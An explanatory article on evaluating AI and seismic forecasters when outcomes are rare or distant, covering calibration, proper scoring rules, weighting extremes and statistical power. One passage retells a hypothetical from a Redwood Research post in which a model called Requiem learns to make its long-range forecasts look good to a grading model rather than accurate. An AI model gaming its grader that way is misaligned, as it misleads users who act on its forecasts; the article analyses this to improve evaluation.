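# Evaluating AI forecasters when outcomes are rare or decades away

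## Why is a forecast of a rare or distant event hard to check?

An AI forecaster is a system, today usually a large language model, that assigns probabilities to future events, such as a bill passing, a war ending this year, or an earthquake striking a given city. People can check it the way they check a weather service, by recording its probabilities and comparing them with what happened. This works when outcomes come often and soon. But large earthquakes are rare, and many questions people now ask AI systems will not be resolved for decades. Seismologists have long worked under these conditions, and people who evaluate AI can learn from their tests and mistakes.

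Suppose two systems forecast damaging earthquakes in the same region. System A puts the chance at 1% a year and system B at 3%, a difference large enough to matter for insurance premiums and building codes. Ten years then pass without an earthquake. The probability of this was about 90% if A is right (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 74% if B is right (0.97 to the tenth power). The result favors A by a factor of only 1.2, so someone who initially considered the two equally likely to be right should now give A about a 55% chance. An earthquake in year eleven would shift the evidence toward B, which gave it three times the probability that A did, but it still wouldn't be conclusive. Telling the two apart with confidence would take centuries, or observations from many regions at once.

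*Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, explains why the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee now lists two probabilities for a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake off the Pacific coast within 30 years. One model gives "60–90% or higher" and the other gives 20–50%. The committee says it cannot determine which is scientifically better. The record includes at least nine such earthquakes since 684, usually 100 to 150 years apart, so there is little data to judge either model by. Waiting 30 years won't help much either. If we use 75% and 35% as rough midpoints, an earthquake in that time would favor the higher figure by only about two to one, and no earthquake would favor the lower one by about two and a half to one.

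### Too few events, too long a wait, and a forecaster that may not say what it believes

A forecast of a rare or distant event is hard to check because of three separate problems that can occur together: there may be too few events to compare with the forecasts, the wait for an outcome may be too long, and the forecaster may be reporting something other than its real opinion. A question *resolves* when its outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast. The *horizon* is the time between the forecast and when the question resolves.

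A forecast of a rare event can still resolve quickly. On November 28, 2026, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. *Aftershocks Appear to Taper Off One Day After the 5.0-Magnitude Quake* (2026) quotes the Caltech seismologist Lucy Jones as saying that a larger earthquake follows such a quake within three days about 5% of the time. No larger earthquake followed in those three days. The next shock in the same area was a smaller one on December 3, according to FOX 11's *4.0 magnitude earthquake strikes near Manhattan Beach in Southern California* (2026). The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes similar forecasts after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in the United States, as *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* describes. The forecasts start about 20 minutes after the shock and cover the next day, week,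 month and year. A forecaster who gives a daily probability of a large aftershock collects 365 outcomes in a year, but nearly all of them are "no".

A forecast of a distant event can be hard to check even when the event isn't rare. Forecasts of whether each country will have more people in 2050 than today can be checked against about 200 outcomes, but not until 2050. *Predicted odds For 'the Big One' as earthquakes hit California* (Edwards, 2026) cites an official estimate of a 75% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in Southern California in the 30 years from 2014. A "yes" could be recorded on any day in that period, but a "no" can't be recorded before 2044. Until such questions close, the record can therefore include early successes but no failures.

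The remaining difficulty is that forecasters can have reasons to report a probability other than the one they actually hold. Reporting the one they hold is called *honesty*. Japan's committee is a mild example of the difficulty, and it is open about its choice. JST reports that the committee prefers to emphasize the higher of its two ranges, on the principle that one should act when in doubt. South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) accordingly gives "60 to 90 per cent or higher" as the government's figure. Emphasizing the higher range may be good advice for people planning evacuations, but it is not evidence that the higher range is more accurate.

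Training can make an AI system's reported forecasts differ from its actual opinion. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines a model called Requiem in August 2032. Its one-week and two-week forecasts are very well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts beat the best human forecasters. When a user asks about an election three months away, Requiem gives more polished reasoning than usual, but events keep diverging from its answer, even on intermediate points that its short-range record suggests it should have got right. In the story, this happens because training always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered. The reward could depend on what happened only if the question resolved within about a month. A second model graded longer-range answers immediately, so Requiem learned to make them look good to the grader. It could have forecast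 the election better, but its training had not rewarded accuracy at that range.

The story is invented, but the same thing can happen whenever the reward for a forecast comes early and the outcome comes late. Honesty also gets harder to check as outcomes get scarcer. Someone who deliberately skews each day's rain forecast builds up a bad record within months, but someone who skews a forecast for 2050 has no record to check until then.

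### Calibrated and useless, honest and wrong

A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose occurrence can later be checked. The older alternative in seismology is the alarm, which is a yes or no. One missed earthquake counts against an alarm but hardly counts against a probability, unless the probability was 0. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, mention an estimate of about 0.001 for a sizeable earthquake near L'Aquila, in central Italy, in the days before the destructive one of 2009. The estimate may have been sound even though the earthquake happened, because events with a probability of 0.001 occur about once in every thousand occasions. Checking the estimate would require knowing what happened on the other 999 or so.

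Forecasts are *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is a property of a whole body of forecasts, never of a single one. A forecaster can achieve it without special knowledge by repeating the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind happen. For example, the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's page *Earthquake Prediction* puts the number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more at about 17 a year worldwide. A forecaster could therefore announce every morning, without looking at any data, a chance of a little under 5% that one will strike somewhere on Earth that day. Over the years these forecasts would be nearly perfectly calibrated, but they would give no information about which day or which country an earthquake would strike.

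The morning announcement lacks *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Whether a forecast discriminates depends on which cases one compares. The 5% from Los Angeles does not discriminate among earthquakes. It is a base rate that applies to all of them alike, because a quake that precedes a bigger one looks like any other. "We have never found a discriminant for foreshocks," Jones said. But the 5% discriminates very well among days. By Jones's recollection, the Los Angeles area had last had a shock above magnitude 5 in 2014, which makes the chance of one in an ordinary three-day stretch something like one in a thousand, far below 5%.

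Serafini and colleagues separate how well a forecast agrees with the data from its *sharpness*, meaning how little uncertainty it expresses. A reader comparing two forecasts for 2050 can see from the forecasts themselves which is sharper, but can't tell which is better until there are outcomes to check them against.

A forecaster can honestly report what it believes and still be wrong because its data are bad. Until 2025 the Japanese committee put the probability of the Nankai earthquake at about 80%, and we need not doubt that it believed its own calculation. But the calculation relied on measurements of how far the ground rose at a single port, Murotsu, in three past earthquakes, and later research found errors in those measurements, according to JST. A forecaster can also state a probability it doesn't believe and happen to be closer to the truth. So even when the outcome is known, it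 is mainly evidence about the forecast's accuracy and only indirect evidence about the forecaster's honesty.

### Predicting an earthquake and forecasting a rate

Seismologists distinguish between predictions and forecasts, though ordinary speech does not. USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* defines a *prediction* as specifying the date and time, the place and the magnitude. A *forecast* gives the chance of an earthquake of some size in some area over a window of time. According to PreventionWeb's *Nobody can predict earthquakes, but we can forecast them. Here's how*, no one has ever predicted earthquakes in a way that others could repeat. Isolated predictions have succeeded. USGS describes a warning in China several decades ago that was based on small earthquakes and odd animal behavior, after which many people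 slept outdoors and survived. No such signs preceded China's next large earthquake, and thousands died. People can also make predictions so vague that they are bound to come true. USGS gives the example of a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, which has a base rate close to 100%.

Forecasting earthquake rates is possible because large numbers of earthquakes follow a regular pattern. Under the *Gutenberg–Richter law*, earthquakes become about ten times less frequent with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The formula is log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some region and period, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Starting from 17 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 and up, the law gives roughly 170 of magnitude 6 and up, 1,700 of magnitude 5 and up, and one or two of magnitude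 8 and up. Data is therefore scarcest for the events people most want forecasts of.

The other regularity is clustering. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, a rule that Fusakichi Omori published in 1894. sisma's *Aftershocks, Liquefaction and Other Earthquake Hazards Explained* (2026) gives the example of about half as many aftershocks on the second day as on the first. An older forecasting method, which USGS has used and refined, assumes that the main shock triggers all of them. In today's standard model, ETAS (*epidemic-type aftershock sequence*), every earthquake triggers more, including the aftershocks. The expected rate of earthquakes is a steady background rate plus a contribution from each earlier earthquake nearby, which is greater for larger earthquakes and fades with time. According to slides from the seismology consortium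 IRIS (2018), other aftershocks trigger about half of all aftershocks.

The ETAS earthquake model does well in tests on later earthquakes, which Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, call solid evidence of its value. But they write that for the very largest events, most versions are scarcely better than assuming a constant rate. Most versions draw each new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg–Richter distribution without regard to what came before, so a big earthquake raises the expected number of later earthquakes but not the chance that any given one will be large. The usual overall score can hide this weakness, because it gives as much credit for anticipating a magnitude 3 as a magnitude 7, and there are about ten thousand times as many earthquakes at or above the lower threshold. A model can therefore score very well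 mostly on events that matter little. An AI system's record on thousands of resolved questions about the next week could likewise hide poor forecasts of rare or distant events.

### Testing on the past and on the future

Because outcomes are so scarce, the obvious approach is to use past ones. A *retrospective test* scores a method on past events that its makers could know about. A *pseudo-prospective test* also uses past events, but gives the method only the data available at each date. Seismologists have done this for the earthquakes that led up to the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. A *prospective test* scores forecasts fixed before the events happened, and seismologists have set up testing centers for this.

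Hindsight can bias tests on past events in ways that are easy to miss. Two days before the magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Japan in 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck. According to USGS, seismologists first called it the mainshock and reclassified it as a foreshock only after the larger one. Anyone who now searches old catalogs for the signs that foreshocks give is therefore using labels that did not exist at the time. A prospective test avoids this problem but takes as long as the forecast horizon. A 30-year forecast takes 30 years to check, and by then the model will be long out of use, since AI systems seem to be replaced every few months.

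People ask for long-range forecasts anyway because they have decisions to make now, and they will probably act on the answers before anyone can score them. Arun considers asking an AI whether competing AI companies will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months, and which technique for catching misaligned models will prove most effective. The comparison with seismology is also weaker here, because companies, unlike faults, may respond to what people publish about them. In Arun's example, the AI forecasts that most of the companies will speed up. Each company reads the forecast, concludes that it can't be the only one to go slowly, and speeds up. The forecast then scores as accurate, although it helped cause the outcome.

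## What do proper scoring rules guarantee, and what changes when events are rare?

A scoring rule turns a forecast probability and an outcome into a number, and some natural rules reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster loses points equal to the distance between the probability it reports and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If its actual estimate of the chance of an earthquake is 10% and it reports 10%, it loses 0.9 points if the earthquake happens and 0.1 points if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.18. If it reports 0% instead, it loses 1 point if the earthquake happens and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.10. Under this rule, a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0% for any event it considers less than 50% likely.

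A *proper scoring rule* removes that temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, and its penalty is S(p, y), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected penalty is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). The rule is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q minimizes this expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a forecaster could not improve by being dishonest. McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

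### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The *Brier score* is (p − y)², and lower is better. Its expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying this out gives p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a false report raises the expected score by exactly (p − q)².

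The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is ln p after an event and ln(1 − p) after a non-event. Higher scores are better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p varies is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive below q, zero at q and negative above it, so the expected score peaks only at the honest report, p = q. Reporting any other p lowers the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

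There are infinitely many other proper scores, and for yes/no events the same kind of graph describes them all. It plots an honest forecaster's expected penalty against its belief q. For the Brier score, this curve is q(1 − q), which peaks at one half. The tangent to the curve at a report p shows, by its height at q, the expected penalty of someone who believes q but reports p. Because the curve is concave, the tangent never falls below it, so misreporting never lowers the expected penalty. The gap between the tangent and the curve at q is the extra expected penalty from misreporting, and it grows faster as p moves away from q where the curve bends more sharply.

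This guarantee concerns expected scores calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, and it assumes that the forecaster is optimizing only its expected score. It doesn't make those beliefs correct. If q is instead the true probability, the same algebra shows that a forecaster that reports q beats all others on average, though it may lose in any given sample. Propriety also doesn't determine how to rank two forecasters that are both wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank them differently, even with unlimited data.

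### What an average Brier score contains

An average Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, but one can separate them by grouping forecasts that state the same probability. Let group k contain a share nₖ of all the forecasts, let pₖ be the probability they state, and let fₖ be the frequency with which the event followed. Let f be the base rate over all groups. Then:

average Brier score = Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

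The sum containing pₖ measures miscalibration. The subtracted sum measures discrimination, meaning how much the groups differ in how often the event occurred. The remaining term, f(1 − f), is the uncertainty, which depends only on the events and equals the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate.

When events are rare, the uncertainty term is much larger than the others. For example, suppose three forecasters give the probability of a damaging earthquake on each of 1,000 days, and 10 of those days have one. The first forecaster always says 0%, and the second always says 1%. The third has some skill. It says 5% on 100 days, which include five of the earthquakes, and about 0.56% on the remaining 900, which include the other five.

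| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0100 | minus infinity |
| Always 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 5% or 0.56% | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0097 | −0.051 |

Flagging a tenth of the days and catching half the earthquakes would be a remarkable achievement in seismology, but it improves the Brier score by less than 2% and the log score by about 9%. Someone reading only the Brier column might think all three forecasters are equally good, including the one that denied any risk.

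The split is useful for diagnosis because miscalibration and poor discrimination need different repairs. If a model's probabilities are all four times too high, dividing them by four fixes the calibration without any new knowledge about earthquakes, whereas poor discrimination requires a better model. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models*, applied a version of the split to five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each small cell of a map of Italy over the coming week. The model with the worst score mainly lacked discrimination. It did well in quiet periods and badly during the 2009 and 2016 earthquake sequences in central Italy. But when they added up each model's forecasts for the whole country, the same model's main fault was miscalibration, so the diagnosis depends on the geographic scale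 of the evaluation.

### A true probability of one in a thousand

Serafini and colleagues compare the two scores at a true probability of 0.001, chosen to resemble the estimate for L'Aquila. The table shows how much the expected loss of each of three forecasts exceeds that of a perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Excess Brier loss | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
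| 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

When an event's true probability is 0.001, the Brier score on average penalizes a tenfold exaggeration 81 times as heavily as a forecast of 0, though both penalties are small. The penalty depends on the absolute distance from the true probability. A forecast of 0 is only 0.001 away, so on average it beats every forecast above 0.002. A forecast of 0.003 therefore scores worse than 0, even though most users would gladly accept an error of a factor of three over being told that the event cannot happen.

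This also weakens the incentive to be honest. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.001 but reports 0 loses one millionth of a point in expectation. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but almost any outside reason to sound reassuring would outweigh that penalty. Likewise, a reward based on the Brier score would give an AI system in training little incentive to distinguish a small risk from none.

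The log score is sensitive to relative errors. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the excess log loss for small errors is about (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so an error of a given size adds roughly 250 times more loss at a true probability of 0.001 than at one half. The Brier score penalizes it equally at both. The log score's drawback is that a single event can decide a ranking. Suppose A forecasts 0.001 and B forecasts 0.00001 on each of 1,000 occasions, and the true probability is 0.001. There is a 37% chance that no event occurs, and B then finishes ahead by about one point. If exactly one event occurs, A finishes ahead by about 3.6 points. If B had forecast 0, that event would have brought an infinite penalty that no later success could offset.

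Serafini and colleagues mention the complaint that a few observations can have too much influence on such comparisons. I don't think this is quite a defect of the log score. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data were under one than under the other. If an event occurs that forecaster A considered a hundred times more likely than forecaster B did, that is strong evidence for A. The event's large influence is a reason to check that it was recorded correctly and whether the result would hold without it.

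Which score to use depends on what people will do with the forecasts. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk, as when a forecast triggers an alarm, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. Brehmer and colleagues argue more generally, starting from someone who takes a precaution, such as an evacuation, whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on what the precaution costs compared with what it would save. Their proper scores for earthquake counts all average the losses from such decisions over many thresholds, but weight the thresholds differently. The quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for counts, weights them all equally, while the Poisson score, the log score's counterpart, gives most weight to small ones. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant for damaging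 earthquakes because the realistic thresholds are very small. In Italy, a version of ETAS came first on the quadratic score and a weighted average of three models came first on the Poisson score, although the gap between those two on the Poisson score was small enough to be chance.

### The score that rewarded disagreement

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which runs prospective tests of earthquake forecasts, has also used a score that is not proper. The seismologists Zhuang and Zechar had practical reasons for devising it. Pairwise comparisons can go in circles, with model A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Some forecasters also leave parts of the map blank, and others issue alarms with no probabilities at all. The *parimutuel gambling score* copes with all of this by treating forecasters as gamblers. In each cell of the map, each of them stakes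 one unit, divided between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to its probabilities. Those who backed the actual outcome share the pot in proportion to their stakes on it. If p̄ is the average forecast, including the forecaster's own, a forecaster who said p wins:

p/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake, and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there is not

If the true probability is q, the expected winnings are (p − p̄)(q − p̄)/(p̄(1 − p̄)). With only two players, the one whose forecast is closer to q wins on average, as under the Brier score.

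Serafini and colleagues prove that it fails with three or more. Suppose that one player reports the truth, q. A player who reports p instead will win more than the truthful one, on average, by:

(p − q)(q − p̄)/(p̄(1 − p̄))

This is positive whenever p and the average p̄ lie on opposite sides of q. So if the average forecast is too high, a player can expect to win more by going too low than by reporting the true probability, and if the average is too low, by going too high. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and three players say 0.001, 0.003 and 0. The average is about 0.0013, which is too high, and the player who said 0 has expected winnings four times those of the player who said 0.001.

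The bias therefore favors a forecast that differs from the others in the direction that corrects their error, even if it overshoots. Serafini and colleagues warn that choosing a model this way could lead to needless alarms if its forecasts are too high and false reassurance if they are too low. The problem gets worse with more players, because one forecast in a large field hardly moves the average. Winnings then rise or fall in nearly a straight line with p, so the best bet is at one extreme. The distance rule has the same defect, which is why it rewards forecasters for calling a 10% risk impossible.

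Seismologists also reintroduced the bias by using the two-player version to score each model separately against a common reference model and then comparing the scores. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference forecast is 0.004, a forecast of 0 scores higher on average than a forecast of 0.001. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often this method would mislead in a test with 10,000 cells, a true probability of 0.001 and a reference forecast of 0.005. When they compared the correct model with one that forecast a third of the true probability, the method almost never favored the correct model and favored the other 33% of the time. The Brier score favored the correct model 21% of the time and the other 0.05% of the time. In the remaining Brier score comparisons, the confidence interval on the score difference was too wide to choose between them.

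A leaderboard for AI forecasters could easily repeat this mistake, since its organizers will want to compare systems with one another. They can do this safely by scoring each system on its own Brier score minus the average Brier score of its rivals. A system can't affect its rivals' scores by changing its own report, so the honest report remains best.

### Scoring only the disasters

People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) cite the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. The *forecaster's dilemma* is that if forecasters expect to be judged only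 after disasters, their safest policy is always to predict disaster.

Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. The outcome is a number that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one third of its variance is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and the "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. In the cases where the outcome is among the highest 5%, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

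Sorting cases by outcome can make a good forecaster look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether anyone predicted it. Demand on extreme days will seem to have been underpredicted even if the forecasts were calibrated. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, perfect forecasts average only 0.67 in cases where the outcome was 2, because reaching 2 usually takes luck in the unpredictable part. Evaluators can avoid this problem by sorting cases by forecast instead. For example, they can check calibration by collecting every case to which an AI system gave 10% and counting how many happened. Looking only at what the system forecast for the wars and crashes that happened favors systems that exaggerate such risks.

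For yes/no events the reward for exaggeration is easy to calculate. Suppose that an evaluator takes any strictly proper score and multiplies it by w₁ when the event happens and by w₀ when it doesn't. The forecaster's best report is then:

w₁q/(w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

Ignoring non-events sets w₀ to zero, which makes 1 the best report however small q is. Milder weights also distort the best report. If events count ten times as much as non-events, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001 should report about 0.0099.

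Lerch and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with unusually high inflation, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. The current-quarter forecasts generally did better when every quarter was scored, as one would expect.

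### Giving extremes more weight without rewarding alarm

An evaluator may still reasonably care more about extremes. The remedy is to fix the weights by what the question asks, before anyone knows the answer. If the Brier score on "Will there be a magnitude 7 earthquake?" counts a hundred times as much as the Brier score on "Will there be a magnitude 4?", and does so whether or not the earthquakes happen, then honesty is still the best policy on both. For forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall or inflation, this idea gives the *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score*:

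twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The squared difference between them is the Brier score for the yes/no question of whether the quantity will be at most z. The integral adds up these scores over all thresholds, using weights w(z) that the evaluator chooses in advance. An evaluator who wants to focus on extremes can set w(z) to 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it. With these weights, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues (lower is better).

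*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a physics-based weather model generally beat three AI models on record-breaking weather when the evaluation counted only records that occurred, but generally lost to them under weighted scores.

A weighted score that ignores everything below a threshold is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster can say anything about ordinary outcomes without penalty. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore combines weighted and unweighted scores when training models, and describes a trade-off between accuracy on common outcomes and on high-impact ones.

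Weighted scores have a more serious weakness when no outcome in the test passes the threshold. Lerch and colleagues show that the forecaster who gave the extremes less probability then gets the better score, even if that probability was too low. Weights also add no information, and in most of their simulations, tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the superior forecaster than tests using ordinary scores. When one of the two competing forecasts is exactly right, theory suggests that the ordinary log score is close to the best one can do. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, barely better than the 0.019 of a forecaster who knows only the base rates.

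Seismologists are now trying out weights of this kind. Frederic Schoenberg has criticized scores that count all earthquakes equally. In *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025), a report to the Statewide California Earthquake Center, he and Alejandra Arjon propose weighting earthquakes by *potency*, which is the area of fault that slipped times the distance it slipped. Potency grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude.

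The report gives no formula for the potency-weighted log score and doesn't discuss whether it is proper. That depends on which terms are weighted. CSEP's forecasts give a separate rate for each narrow band of magnitude, so an evaluator could keep the score proper by multiplying the whole score for each band, including cells and days without earthquakes, by a typical potency for that band. Multiplying only the terms for earthquakes that occurred would reward exaggeration, as in the calculation with w₁ and w₀.

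The report does give a formula for a companion measure, Q, which is the average rate that a model forecast at the times and places of the largest 5% of earthquakes, divided by the average rate it forecast everywhere. A model that forecasts the same rate everywhere scores about 1, and higher scores are better. But Q isn't proper, because a forecaster who thought large earthquakes were possible in several places would maximize expected Q by putting the whole forecast in the most likely one. SCEC recommends checking separately that a model forecasts the right total number of earthquakes, but a model that put them all in one place could still pass that check.

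Q also varies greatly by chance. STEP, another model based on aftershocks, had the second-highest Q of all the CSEP models in 2014 and the lowest in 2017. Three California earthquakes in 2014 and one in 2017 were in the top 5% of magnitudes.

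## How many events does it take to tell a good forecaster from a bad one?

Ten quiet years hardly separate system A, which puts the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1%, from system B, which puts it at 3%. Log scores show how long it would take. Suppose B is right. In a year with an earthquake, B's score beats A's by ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10. In a quiet year it trails by ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02. Earthquakes come in 3% of years, so B's expected lead grows by:

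0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.013 a year

This lead is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were under B's forecasts than under A's. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely to be right would be about 95% confident in B once the ratio reached 20. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so at 0.013 a year, reaching that ratio would take about 230 years. If the same two forecasts applied in 100 independent regions, it would take a little over two years.

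*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) shows that this kind of division gives the average wait, apart from a correction that matters less as the required ratio rises. Any single wait can be much shorter or longer. After 230 years, the ratio is at least 20 only if seven or more earthquakes have occurred, which is only slightly more likely than not. If A is right instead, its lead grows by about 0.009 a year, and it needs about 325 years to get equally far ahead.

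The wait depends on how many earthquakes occur, so forecasting daily would hardly shorten it. When both probabilities are small and the higher one is right, the expected number of events before the likelihood ratio reaches 20 is roughly ln 20/(ln r − 1 + 1/r), where r is the higher forecast divided by the lower.

| Higher forecast divided by lower | Expected number of events needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
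| 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 42 |
| 1.1 | 680 |

We would need to observe more than 600 wars to show that an AI system's probabilities of war are 10% too high, even if we compared the system with a rival whose probabilities were exactly right.

### How often a test gives no verdict

The *power* of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Suppose an evaluator rejects A's 1% if two or more earthquakes occur in 30 years. If A is right, this happens only about 4% of the time, so false alarms are rare. But if B is right, it happens only 23% of the time, so the test would usually miss a threefold error. Raising the power to nearly 80%, with a false alarm rate of 5%, would take about 260 years and a threshold of six or more earthquakes.

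The 10,000-cell comparison by Serafini and colleagues, between forecasts of 0.001 and a third of that, also has low power and usually favors neither forecast. If the higher forecast is right, about 10 earthquakes should occur, but the Brier score favors it only if more than 12 do, which happens just 21% of the time. The log score favors it only if more than 11 occur, which happens 30% of the time. If the lower forecast is right, both scores favor it only if fewer than two earthquakes occur, which happens about 15% of the time.

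The threshold is higher than 10 because Serafini and colleagues allow for both forecasts being wrong. The higher forecast has the better expected Brier score whenever the true expected number of earthquakes is above 6.7, halfway between the two forecasts' totals of 3.3 and 10. After 10 earthquakes, a 95% confidence interval for that number still extends down to 4.8. Its lower end first exceeds 6.7 at 13 earthquakes. An evaluator who knew that one of the two forecasts was exactly right would need only nine earthquakes for a likelihood ratio of 20, and would get them two times in three if the higher forecast was the right one. Without that knowledge, 80% power requires about six times as many cells. An evaluator can do all these calculations before a test begins to find out whether it is worth running.

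Where earthquakes occur can distinguish models sooner than how many occur. Gerstenberger, Rhoades and Zechar (2010), in *How Long Will it Take to Obtain Meaningful Test Results*, compared two maps of where earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more should occur in California, excluding aftershocks. One came from the 1996 USGS national hazard model and the other from a model by Helmstetter and colleagues. They required 80% power. If the USGS map was right, five earthquakes were enough to rule out the Helmstetter map, but if the Helmstetter map was right, ruling out the USGS map took 13. Magnitudes were less informative. Distinguishing the USGS model's magnitude distribution from the earthquake catalog's took 14 earthquakes if the catalog's was right and 56 if the model's was. Since nobody knows in advance which model is right, careful evaluators have to plan for the larger number.

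Gerstenberger and colleagues also tested the Helmstetter model on randomly chosen stretches of the historical record. It usually passed a test of the total number of earthquakes over five years, but failed over 20 and 50 years. It also failed tests of location more often as the stretches grew longer. They suspected that the model was slightly wrong in many places rather than badly wrong in a few, so its errors showed only once enough earthquakes had accumulated. The results were preliminary, and the 50-year stretches overlapped heavily because the record is short. But CSEP's long-term tests lasted five years, and passing a test of that length was evidently weak evidence that a model was accurate.

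Failing a test can also mislead, since no model is exactly right and a long enough test will reject them all. Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2013), in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*, illustrate this with an artificial forecast, built after the fact by giving every cell half the number of earthquakes that had occurred there. It failed the test of the total number of earthquakes every year, although it scored far better than any real model. A forecast that treated every place on Earth alike failed only five of 12 tests, while a model that used the locations of past earthquakes failed nine. Taroni and colleagues recommend using such tests to find a model's weaknesses and comparing models directly to decide which is better.

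### Trading space for time

Testing forecasts in more places provides more events, an approach the seismologist David Jackson calls "trading space for time". Taroni and colleagues had 91 to 108 earthquakes a year for their global test, whereas a test in Italy had collected nine in about four years. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer argue that only global tests can include enough large earthquakes, though most of the competing models cover a single region.

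Pooling assumes that a method's quality carries over from one place to another. Accurate forecasts across 100 regions would be good evidence for B's method, but B could still be wrong about the one region where someone is writing a building code. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) found some support for the assumption in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?* They tested a global model, GEAR1, against regional ones on earthquakes from 2014 through 2021. GEAR1 came first in New Zealand, second in California and third in Italy, but those rankings depended on only 47, 38 and 11 earthquakes, respectively.

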